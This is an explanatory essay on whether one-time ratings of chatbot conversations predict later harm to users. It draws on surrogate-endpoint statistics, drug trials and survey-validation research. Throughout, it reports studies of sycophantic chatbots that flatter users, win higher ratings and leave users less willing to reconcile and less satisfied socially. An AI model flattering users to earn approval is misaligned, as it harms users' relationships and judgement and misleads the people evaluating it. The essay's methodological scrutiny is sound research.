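# Do one-time ratings of chatbot transcripts predict harm in real use?

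## What do transcript ratings measure, and what counts as harm in real use?

People now bring quarrels, health worries and career plans, as well as homework, to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To find out whether this harms them, researchers often rely on one-shot ratings, in which someone reads or holds a single conversation and judges it immediately. Companies use similar judgements to compare and train the language models behind chatbots. Usage harm is a lasting setback to a person's health, beliefs, skills, relationships or interests caused by chatbot use, and most of it would happen after the rating.

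Suppose a woman is still upset after quarrelling with her sister about money. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which replies warmly that her reaction made sense, and she rates the reply 6 out of 7. Her rating doesn't measure whether the sisters have made peace three weeks later.

In a transcript-rating study, outsiders would read the finished conversation and rate the reply, and the researchers would learn nothing about the sister. In a vignette study, other people would imagine themselves in the woman's place and say what they would do. In a live-chat study, the woman would talk to the chatbot herself, and the researchers would have her own rating of 6 and perhaps a measure of how willing she felt that afternoon to apologise.

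Other methods get closer to the three-week mark:

- Field logs, the records of conversations that people had for their own purposes, show what the two of them wrote, but the outcome is missing unless she comes back and mentions it.
- A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can ask her how things stand with her sister, but her answer can't show whether the chatbot made any difference.
- A randomized deployment, which assigns people by chance to use or stop using a chatbot (or one version of it) in daily life, can show the average difference across many people, though not what the chatbot did to her in particular.

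### The rating formats

| Format | Who judges | What they see | What they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | The person who typed the message, or a paid worker | Two replies side by side | Which is better? |
| Safety label | A bystander | Someone else's finished conversation | Is the last reply unsafe? |
| Expert rubric | A clinician or other specialist | A finished conversation, often with a simulated user | Did the chatbot do what it should have? |
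| Vignette | Someone imagining the situation | A written scenario and a reply | How right was I, and what would I do now? |
| Rating after a live chat | The person who held the chat | Their own conversation | The same, plus how good the chatbot was |
| Thumbs-up button | The actual user, when they feel like it | A reply to their own message | Whatever they take the button to mean |

Chatbot Arena, the best-known source of pairwise choices, is a public website where a visitor types a message, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for the left reply, the right reply, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of these votes, all on models that did not change from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters' standards rose over time, with the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models growing by 1.71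 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner. Like a "both are bad" vote, a score of 6 out of 7 is an absolute judgment, so it probably depends partly on what the rater is used to. Choices between two replies are steadier, but they don't show whether either reply was acceptable.

Arena voters are also volunteers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, reports that its users are disproportionately people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that the arena set-up can make conversations shorter than everyday ones.

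Safety labels come from people who weren't part of the conversation. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States read the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to goad a chatbot into a bad answer. The raters marked the chatbot's last reply "yes", "no" or "unsure" on 16 criteria covering topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. *SimBench* (2025) reprints an item from a related set of 990 conversations. After some small talk about whether somebody is all right, the chatbot's last line is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." It's hard to tell whether that line is unsafe without knowing who the user was.

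Experts rate transcripts against a checklist. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of adolescent mental-health conversations, three clinicians first decided whether a criterion applied and then whether the chatbot had met it, partly met it or missed it. Their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed mostly about when a criterion applied.

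In vignette and live-chat studies, participants usually give scores on a scale, most often from 1 to 7. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both formats to study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter its user without good reason. The vignettes were disputes from an online forum whose readers had blamed the person posting. Participants imagined being that person, read a reply that either took their side or didn't, and scored how right they had been. In the live version, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real past conflict of their own. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of the questions. For example, willingness to make up was measured by averaging the scores for three statements, including "I should apologize for what happened".

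The thumbs-up button is the only format in the table that is part of ordinary use. It is also the vaguest, because a user may press it when an answer is correct, kind or just quick.

### Preference, harm and intention

In these formats, people answer three different questions: which option they prefer, whether the content is harmful, and what they would do next. Studies and training schemes often conflate these questions.

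Some of the mixing goes back to the data used to train models to be helpful. Workers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) answered two separate questions. In ordinary chats they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, and in chats meant to provoke the model they picked the more harmful one. They largely decided for themselves what "harmful" meant; *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the resulting dataset, notes the lack of explicit guidelines. Labellers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) were told to combine helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in one ranking. They were usually to put harmlessness and truthfulness before helpfulness, except when one reply was much more helpful, only slightly less safe and the stakes were low. In borderline cases they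 were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive". The ranking alone therefore doesn't show which of the three decided a labeller's choice.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States chat with two models at once, then compare them overall and, separately, on "Trust, Ethics & Safety." People called a tie 10 percent of the time overall, but 65 percent of the time on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been about equally safe. It seems at least as likely that the chats, which had a median length of six turns and covered topics people chose themselves, rarely tested the models' safety.

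People can prefer replies that leave them with worse intentions. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who got flattering replies rated them higher but were less willing to repair the quarrel. A researcher who had collected only the quality ratings would have concluded that flattery was an improvement. But willingness to apologise, recorded minutes after the chat, is only a person's prediction of their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

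### Where harm shows up

Readers can spot some harms from the text alone, such as a reply that encourages violence or claims to be human. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for faults like these, including flattery, claims to have feelings, and tricks that keep a conversation going. It uses 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real chats, and another language model checks the replies. The test leaves out requirements about long-term interaction because a single reply can't show whether a chatbot meets them.

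Raters can recognize other harms only if they know facts outside the transcript. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project. A chatbot tells them the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. The transcript reads well, so a rater would have to know the site to notice the error. Quarrels pose a similar problem because both the chatbot and the rater get only one side of the story.

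A third kind of harm builds up over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who raises signs of mental distress ten times in one conversation with one who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is about the same, but the single conversation may be curiosity or exploration, while the ten weeks may mean that something is going wrong. A rater who gets one of the weekly transcripts sees only a passing remark.

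Some harm is rare but severe. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a chat could leave the user with a distorted picture of reality. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean ten thousand cases among a hundred million conversations. A small study will often miss such cases. At a rate of one in a thousand, a sample of 800 conversations has about a 45 percent chance of containing none. The researchers refer only to *potential* harm because they could analyse only single transcripts and mostly could not see what users went on to believe or do.

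One conversation can fall under several of these headings. For example, the reply to the angry sister may be wrong about what happened and also be the fifth such reply that month.

### Reading the numbers

In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot at all (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Random assignment matters because people who seek out a flattering chatbot may already be lonelier or angrier than people who don't. It tends to spread such differences evenly across the groups, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot.

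Over the three weeks, people who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Dividing the 0.19-point difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another, gives an effect size (d) of 0.20, which is small by the usual conventions. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 58 percent of the neutral group would be above the flattered group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

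A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the quality of the flattering chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. The interval accounts only for chance variation. Even a narrow interval doesn't show whether the result also holds for other people, systems, settings and outcomes, which is a question of external validity.

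### The case against single sessions

During those three weeks, people who used the flattering chatbot consistently reported feeling more understood and finding the conversations more helpful. Based on session ratings alone, it would have looked like the better product. Ibrahim and colleagues found the drop in satisfaction only because they also asked about the rest of people's lives.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with that experiment, had already argued that replies which look benign one at a time can add up to something harmful. In its hypothetical example, a student talks to an AI companion every day for months, and the student's decisions and emotional dependence gradually shift even though every reply passes the standard safety tests. The paper adds that most tests assume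 one universal user, and that showing a reply manipulated someone requires measuring its effect on that person, not just finding manipulative language in the reply. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to training, arguing that labels from single sessions are cheap to collect and easy to optimise for, while regret, entrenched beliefs and over-reliance go largely unmeasured.

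The logic of this argument is hard to fault, but the evidence is thinner, since these are position papers and much of their support comes from hypothetical examples or press reports of people in crisis. They show that a short test could miss a harm, but not how often that happens. There is also some evidence on the other side. When Huang and colleagues moved from opening messages to conversations of two to five turns, faults became more common, but the differences between models stayed much the same. The opening reply was therefore a decent guide for the narrow purpose of comparing models on faults visible in the text. The paper on interaction harms also allows that a quick test for a pattern in the text may be good enough once experiments with people have tied that pattern to an effect on users.

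### Why researchers still use short studies

Money is the obvious reason researchers use one-time ratings. Cheng and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for a 12-minute vignette survey and $4 for a 20-minute live chat, so 800 vignette answers cost roughly $2,000 in participants' pay. In the three-week experiment, participants had to come back every other day.

Speed also matters because the models keep changing. On the test by Huang and colleagues, xAI's Grok models went from the highest rate of faults to the lowest in 19 months. A study that follows users for a year may describe a chatbot that few people still use.

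A short study also gives the researcher more control, because everyone can read replies to the same quarrel that differ only in flattery. Longer studies lose some of that control. Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants drop out, that people who know someone is logging their chats may behave differently, and that even the long experiments typically last only weeks. Field logs avoid the artificial setting, but companies hold most of them, and logs alone can't establish cause.

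Ethical limits may affect the results most. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts for their live chats and debriefed participants afterwards. Those precautions were right, but they also meant that the researchers could not observe the most serious harms. Simulated users are one way around this, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that a simulation can't reveal a risk that was absent from the data behind it.

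## What would it mean for a rating to predict a harm?

Researchers will keep running short studies, so it matters what they hope a rating can predict. Suppose people rate a flattering chatbot and a neutral one after a single conversation. Someone could use those ratings to support five claims about harm in real use. The examples use invented numbers.

| Claim | Example | Data that would check it |
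|---|---|---|
| Direction | The flattering chatbot does more harm than the neutral one | A randomized deployment of both |
| Size | It cuts the share of users who make up after a quarrel from 60 to 55 percent | A randomized deployment large enough for a precise estimate |
| Ranking | It is the third most harmful of ten chatbots | Randomized deployments covering all ten |
| Prevalence | It does lasting harm to 1 user in 2,000 | A very large deployment with a comparison group |
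| Who | It mostly harms people who live alone | A deployment large enough to compare kinds of user |

A measure can correctly predict the direction of each option's effect and still rank the options wrongly. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe a Swedish trial of two whooping-cough vaccines. One cut cases by 85 percent compared with a placebo and the other by 58 percent, but the less effective vaccine did better on the two leading antibody measures. Someone relying on antibodies would have correctly preferred either vaccine to none, but would have chosen the less effective of the two.

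The ranking can also be right when the prevalence is far off. Raters might mark 1, 2 and 4 percent of three chatbots' conversations as harmful, while the chatbots do lasting harm to 1, 2 and 3 users in 10,000. The order would be correct, but the percentages would be at least a hundred times too high. If the true prevalence were one user in 2,000, a system that flagged one user in 2,000 at random would match it but be useless for finding the people in trouble.

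Finding those people doesn't establish cause and effect either. Users who give a chat a low score may be doing worst a month later because they were in the worst state to begin with. The rating would then identify people at risk without showing that the chatbot had harmed them, or that another chatbot would have been better for them. Fleming and Powers make the same point about medical tests: "a prognostic factor does not an effect modifier make".

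What a rating has to predict depends on the decision. A company choosing between two versions of a model may only need to know which is more harmful, but a government deciding whether chatbots need a public-health response has to know how many people they harm.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers who can't wait years to count deaths often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this a surrogate, and a one-time rating can serve as a surrogate for later harm. Let T be the chatbot's behaviour (flattering or neutral), S the rating and Y the later harm.

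The statistical definition comes from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. For him, S is a surrogate for Y if a test of whether T affects S is also a valid test of whether T affects Y. His main criterion for this, in today's notation, is

Y ⟂ T | S

or "Y is independent of T, given S". Once we know someone's rating, learning which chatbot they used should tell us nothing more about their risk of harm. S must also have some bearing on Y, since otherwise a change in the rating could mean nothing for harm.

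This criterion is hard to meet. Among users who described a quarrel with their sister and rated the conversation 6 out of 7, some gave the 6 because the flattering chatbot agreed with them, and others because the neutral one helped them see their sister's side. The criterion requires both groups to be equally likely to make peace, and the same must hold at every other rating. It fails if the chatbot affects the quarrel in any way that the rating doesn't reflect, for instance by giving the user a false belief that they never notice.

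Prentice's example was breast cancer screening, with a diagnosis of "advanced" cancer standing in for death from the disease. "Advanced" would have to be defined broadly enough that women without that diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from the disease, and strictly enough that women with it had the same risk whether or not they were screened. An "unsafe" label on transcripts must meet the same two conditions. Unlabelled replies should almost never lead to harm, and labelled replies from one chatbot should be as dangerous as those from another.

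A surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion does so only for the particular treatments being compared. Blood pressure might work for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A rating that works for comparing levels of flattery may likewise fail for comparing chatbots with and without a memory of past chats. Prentice also deliberately required only a qualitative link, so meeting the criterion doesn't establish how large the harm is. The criterion applies to whole groups, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that it can hold even when some individuals' surrogate improves while their outcome gets worse.

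### Why a correlation between people isn't enough

Following the raters for a month could show whether those who liked their conversation more are doing better. But even a strong correlation between S and Y across people wouldn't show that a change to the chatbot which raises S will also improve Y.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why a treatment's effect on a surrogate may not predict its effect on the outcome in cancer trials, and its reasons apply fairly well to chatbot ratings. Something else may affect both measures. For example, a calm person with good friends may rate chatbots generously and also patch up quarrels quickly. The treatment may also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Finally, people may react to the surrogate itself. Doctors often give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours haven't disappeared, which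 can help those patients catch up. Similarly, a woman who finds the chatbot's answer useless may phone a friend, who talks her into apologising.

Fleming and Powers describe a trial in which the correlation held but was misleading. In the trial, 1,233 patients with kidney failure took a standard or high dose of a drug that raises the share of red cells in the blood. On both doses, patients with more red cells were less likely to die. The high dose raised the share of red cells, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30 percent, partly by making blood clots more likely.

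*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a chatbot example of the gap between correlation and effect. In a four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different ways of talking to a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Since nobody assigned the amount of use, heavy use may have been a symptom of their troubles rather than a cause.

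### The surrogate paradox

In the extreme case, called the surrogate paradox, T improves S and a better S goes with a better Y, yet T makes Y worse.

Suppose that being in a good mood after a chat helps people make peace, so that each extra point on the rating scale adds 2 percentage points to the share who do. Suppose also that flattery raises ratings by half a point, which adds 1 percentage point, but convinces people that they were right, which subtracts 5 percentage points whatever rating they give. Flattery then lowers the share who make peace by 4 percentage points, even though it raises ratings and the good mood behind higher ratings helps people make peace.

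The paradox can arise without a second route if people respond differently. Suppose flattery cheers up 30 users in 100, but those 30 stop trying to apologise once they feel better. A better mood would help the other 70, but flattery doesn't improve their mood. On average, flattery raises mood and a better mood helps, but flattery harms the only people whose mood it improves.

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were unusually likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and more than 250,000 Americans a year received them, according to Fleming and Powers. In *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health recalls that many doctors thought a trial would be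 unethical because they believed the drugs clearly worked.

CAST randomly assigned patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already responded before the comparison began. Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

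Lauer points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol do prevent strokes, heart attacks or early deaths, so it would be a mistake to treat CAST as typical. But CAST shows that a surrogate can be unsafe even when each step of the reasoning behind it sounds sensible.

In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery raised ratings but lowered satisfaction with social life. These are two of the paradox's three parts. The third would be that people who rate their chats higher generally have better social lives, which seems plausible.

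Statisticians have looked for conditions that exclude the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives some that researchers can test on observed data, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several later attempts. All of these approaches still require someone to have measured the outcome.

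### Comparing effects across experiments

A more direct test uses whole experiments as its data points. Imagine twenty randomized deployments, each comparing two versions of a chatbot. Each one collects ratings on the first day and checks on users three months later. Every experiment then yields two numbers, the effect on the rating (ΔS) and the effect on later harm (ΔY). The researcher plots the twenty points and fits a straight line:

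ΔY = a + b × ΔS + error

R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in ΔY that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the line would not help predict the effect on harm, to 1, where the effect on ratings would predict it exactly. The slope b also matters, because a high R² with a slope in the unexpected direction would mean that better-rated versions did more harm. If the intercept a is far from zero, two versions with identical ratings could still differ in harm. A good fit would support claims about direction, size and ranking, but not about how common the harm is or who suffers it.

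Buyse and colleagues show that this measure can differ greatly from a correlation across patients. In one analysis of breast cancer, patients whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, R² was 0.03, so a drug's effect on tumours barely predicted its effect on relapse and death. Survival without a recurrence was a much better surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials.

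These figures can be imprecise. With so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval around that 0.85 ran from 0.67 to 1.00. The figures can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed once predicted survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. A later analysis, which covered more trials from a period when patients had more treatments available after progression, found an R² of 0.46.

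There is no natural threshold for how well a surrogate must predict an outcome to count as valid. Germany's health-assessment institute has cut-offs for R², but *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls them arbitrary. Researchers can also accept surrogates on weak evidence. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed 47 studies that had declared this cancer surrogate valid. Only 24 reported an R² of at least 0.6 across trials, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

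*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes how bodies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for often rank the evidence for a surrogate on three levels. The lowest is plausibility, the next is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome across individuals, and the highest is a link between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome across randomized trials. Much of the debate about chatbot ratings still rests on plausibility. Anderson and colleagues argue that single-session tests largely miss delayed harm, which in effect predicts a low R². They may well be right, but testing this would require a set of randomized deployments with comparable outcomes.

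Technology companies are in the best position to run that test. They constantly run randomized deployments, known as A/B tests, and keep the results. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to use these results to choose a quick measure, or a weighted mix of several, for future tests. A chatbot company could do the same if it had measured how users were doing, not just whether they kept coming back.

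When a language model replaces human raters, its score has to stand in for the human rating, which still has to stand in for the later harm. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) warns that the assumptions for these two steps compound and become even harder to justify.

### When the harm is rare

Prevalence and the question of who comes to harm raise a problem of their own, because even an accurate rating struggles with rare events.

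As an illustration, suppose that 1 user in 10,000 comes to serious harm. A flag based on ratings catches 90 percent of these users and wrongly picks out only 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users:

- 100 come to harm, and the flag catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 don't, and the flag picks out 9,999 of them by mistake.

Of the 10,089 people with a flag, 90 (about 0.9 percent) come to harm. Someone with a flag is about 90 times as likely to come to harm as the average user, so the flag could help a company decide whose conversations to review more closely. But more than 99 flags in 100 would be false alarms, and counting flags would overestimate the number of people harmed about a hundredfold.

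False alarms also make it harder to rank chatbots by harm. If a second chatbot harmed twice as many people as the first, 1.018 percent of its users would have flags, compared with 1.009 percent for the first. A tiny difference in false alarms, perhaps because one chatbot uses more dramatic language, could hide or reverse that gap.

A study can also find no harm because it is too small to detect a rare one. Suppose 800 people talk to a chatbot and none of them comes to severe harm. By a shortcut called the rule of three, when an event doesn't occur among n people, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. Here the upper limit is 3/800, or just under 0.4 percent. If the true rate were that high, about one in twenty studies of this size would still find no cases. The result therefore rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 270. Among a hundred million users,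 a rate just below that would mean more than 350,000 people harmed. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, a study would need about 30,000 people and still no cases.

The rule also assumes that the study would have detected the harm and that its participants resemble ordinary users. A single-session study can't rule out any rate of harm that appears a month later, and a study that screens out people in crisis gives little evidence about their risk.

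### From the study to ordinary life

A rating might meet every test so far in one set of experiments and fail elsewhere. Methodologists divide external validity into four dimensions: people, treatments, outcomes and settings. The results of a transcript-rating study can fail to generalize across any of them.

Transcript raters are often paid online workers reading about a stranger's problem, while the users at risk have problems of their own. If the only difference were that users are older, researchers could give older raters more weight. Weighting works when the study has measured the traits that affect both who takes part and how they respond. It can't make up for a group with no raters at all, such as people in the middle of a psychotic episode.

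The treatment in such a study is usually one finished conversation, perhaps with a chatbot that researchers have instructed to flatter. In ordinary use, it may be six months of milder flattery mixed with recipes and help with spreadsheets. The study's result carries over directly only if both have the same average effect. If they don't, reweighting the raters can't correct for the difference, and the researchers would have to use something closer to the real product.

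Prentice's criterion and R² both concern outcomes, and a surrogate can be good for one outcome and bad for another. Fleming and Powers report that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes very well but its effect on heart failure poorly. Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-term risks of chatbots into social and emotional, cognitive, epistemic (to do with what people believe) and clinical risks. A single "harmfulness" score is unlikely to track all four equally well.

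Settings include the country, the product around the model and the date. If every chatbot in a study forgets its users, the study has no data on what happens when a chatbot remembers them. The date matters more here than in most fields. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding still holds at a later time, and argues that fast change in the thing under study can be a large source of error. He was writing about social science in the internet age, before ChatGPT existed.

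The size of an effect carries over only if the differences on all four dimensions do not affect it or can be corrected for. For the direction to carry over, the differences only have to be too small to reverse it. Researchers can test whether the direction holds by deliberately varying the conditions. If flattery makes people less willing to apologise in vignettes and in live chats, with two different models and in several countries, it probably does so in places nobody has studied, though the size of the effect could still vary a good deal.

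## When do stated preferences match behaviour outside AI?

Few researchers have followed chatbot raters long enough to see what they did later. In other fields, researchers have compared people's survey answers with how they vote, whether they exercise and how long they spend on their phones. These studies test whether people's answers predict what happens later, as chatbot ratings would have to do to predict harm in real use.

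### A survey checked against secret ballots

Until 2003, some Swiss towns held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters got a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares how much each detail about an applicant mattered in these votes with how much it mattered in a survey. In 2014, the researchers asked 1,979 citizens from the same towns about invented applicants, described by seven details that closely matched those on the leaflets, such as age, country of origin and command of German.

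Country of origin mattered most by far. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than a similar applicant from the Netherlands.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five survey formats. They later repeated one format with students and staff at a university in Zurich. The gaps below are the percentage-point differences between the effects in the survey and those in the votes.

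| Format | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two written descriptions, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants side by side in a table, must pick one | 4 | 21 |
| One written description, accept or reject | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 |
| University sample: two side by side, must pick one | 7 | 28 |

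The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single written description looked most like the real leaflet, and its average gap was only 4 points, but it showed no clear effect of origin. A researcher who used only that format would have missed the main influence on the votes.

Hainmueller and colleagues think attention explains most of the difference. Of the people who read single descriptions, 72 percent accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent in the best format. Someone who accepts everybody can't reveal what they care about. People who saw pairs also spent about 60 percent longer on the task. But people may also accept everyone to be polite, and it's hard to tell how much was politeness and how much was inattention.

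Cheng and colleagues studied flattery using vignettes in the weaker format, each with one quarrel and one reply. If some participants clicked through without much thought, the study would have understated the effect of flattery. Chatbot Arena's pairwise votes are closer to the better formats. In Switzerland, though, forcing people to choose led them to exaggerate by 21 points the advantage of being born in the country, which was the largest error in the main sample.

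The university sample did far worse than townspeople who used the same format. The penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared, and German and Austrian applicants got penalties of 10 and 8 points instead. This is a bad sign for studies that use paid online workers in place of teenagers or lonely people.

Even the best survey format underestimated how often voters reject applicants, implying a rejection rate of about 21 percent when they had rejected 37 percent of the real applicants. Economists have long known of a similar problem called hypothetical bias, in which people overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. Hainmueller and colleagues note that survey answers about paying for public goods are often a highly unreliable guide to real payments, and that surveys regularly overpredict election turnout.

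The survey could still get the effects of the details right because the generosity applied similarly to most applicants. Chatbot studies also need the error to be similar across the groups they compare. If people overstate their willingness to apologise by the same amount after a flattering chat and after a neutral one, the study still gets the difference between the groups right, but it overestimates the overall share who would apologise.

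### Ranking headlines by how often people share them

A survey can also help rank things. For *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 993 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether they would consider sharing various political headlines. The researchers then counted how often people had actually shared 68 of those headlines on Twitter.

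The correlation between workers' willingness to share a headline and the logarithm of its actual number of shares was 0.47 (the paper's summary gives 0.44, for 67 headlines). The researchers used the logarithm because a few headlines were shared far more than the rest. Each increase of 17 percentage points in the proportion of workers willing to share a headline was associated with about ten times as many shares. Willingness therefore accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation between headlines. That's respectable for a cheap survey, since bots, the news of the day and a headline's first sharer also affect how far it spreads.

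The survey also matched actual sharing by type of headline, with false headlines and headlines with moral language getting fewer shares in both.

But the workers and the Twitter users were different people, so the result can't show whether individuals share what they say they would. Mosleh and colleagues also warn that an intervention that changes survey answers, such as a prompt to think about accuracy, might not change what people do on Twitter. A similar result for chatbots would support using ratings to sort replies by how likely people are to act on them, but it wouldn't show that making a chatbot less flattering changes what its users do.

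### How much behaviour moves when intentions move

Experiments on intentions come closer to that question. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment changed people's intentions and researchers then measured their behaviour. On average, the treatments changed intentions by an effect size (d) of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. Psychologists call this shortfall the intention-behaviour gap.

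The size of the gap varies. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) describes a later review of 25 experiments on diet and exercise, where the effect sizes were 0.64 for intentions and 0.41 for behaviour, and a review of 11 experiments on exercise alone, where they were 0.45 and 0.15. Webb and Sheeran may have overstated the gap, because they kept only experiments with a statistically significant change in intentions, which favours experiments that overestimated that change by chance.

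Conner and Norman also report that, across the experiments Webb and Sheeran reviewed, the correlation between the effect on intentions and the effect on behaviour was 0.57, an R² of about 0.32. That is well above the R² of 0.03 for one medical surrogate, tumour disappearance in breast cancer, but well below the 0.85 for another, survival without a recurrence.

Another 15 experiments barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Even in the experiments that changed intentions, that change explained only part of the effect on behaviour. Intention therefore seems to fail Prentice's criterion, because treatments can also affect behaviour other than through intentions.

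Intentions not to act also predict behaviour better than intentions to act. The US National Cancer Institute's *Behavioral Intentions, Expectations and Willingness* cites a review of health behaviours such as cancer screening. For the typical behaviour, 93 percent of people who didn't intend to do it did not do it, but only about half of those who intended to do it followed through.

Suppose the same percentages applied to apologies, and flattery cut the share of people who intend to apologise from 60 to 50 percent. The share who actually apologised would fall from about 33 to about 29 percent. The survey result would be in the right direction, but the drop in apologies would be less than half the drop in intentions. This assumes that flattery doesn't also affect whether people who still intend to apologise do so.

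People fail to act on their intentions for many ordinary reasons. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, mention forgetting, missing the right moment, having second thoughts and not allowing for strong feelings. A woman who decides to apologise to her sister while calmly filling in a survey may change her mind when her sister answers the phone in a bad temper.

The best sign that people will act on an intention is that it stays the same over time. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones. A one-time rating can't measure stability, and this matters a good deal after a quarrel. Somebody who has just heard from a chatbot that they were right may feel differently after a night's sleep, or may go back and hear it again.

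The wording of a question can also widen the gap between stated preferences and behaviour. According to the National Cancer Institute, a question about intentions predicts behaviour best when it specifies the same action, target, context and time as the behaviour. "I should apologize for what happened", one of the statements that Cheng and colleagues used, does poorly by this standard. It is about what would be right, and people can sincerely agree with it without planning to apologize.

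People may do some harmful things without ever having intended to. The National Cancer Institute notes that most adolescents say they don't intend to take risks with their health, but many take them when an opportunity comes up. Similarly, few people plan to spend half the night talking to a chatbot. Asking them in advance whether they intend to would probably miss most of those who end up doing it.

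### Reports of past behaviour

Asking people afterwards what they did introduces errors of memory. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) gathered studies that measured media use, mostly on phones, through both self-reports and electronic logs. The correlation between the two was 0.38 across 66 comparisons with 52,007 participants in total.

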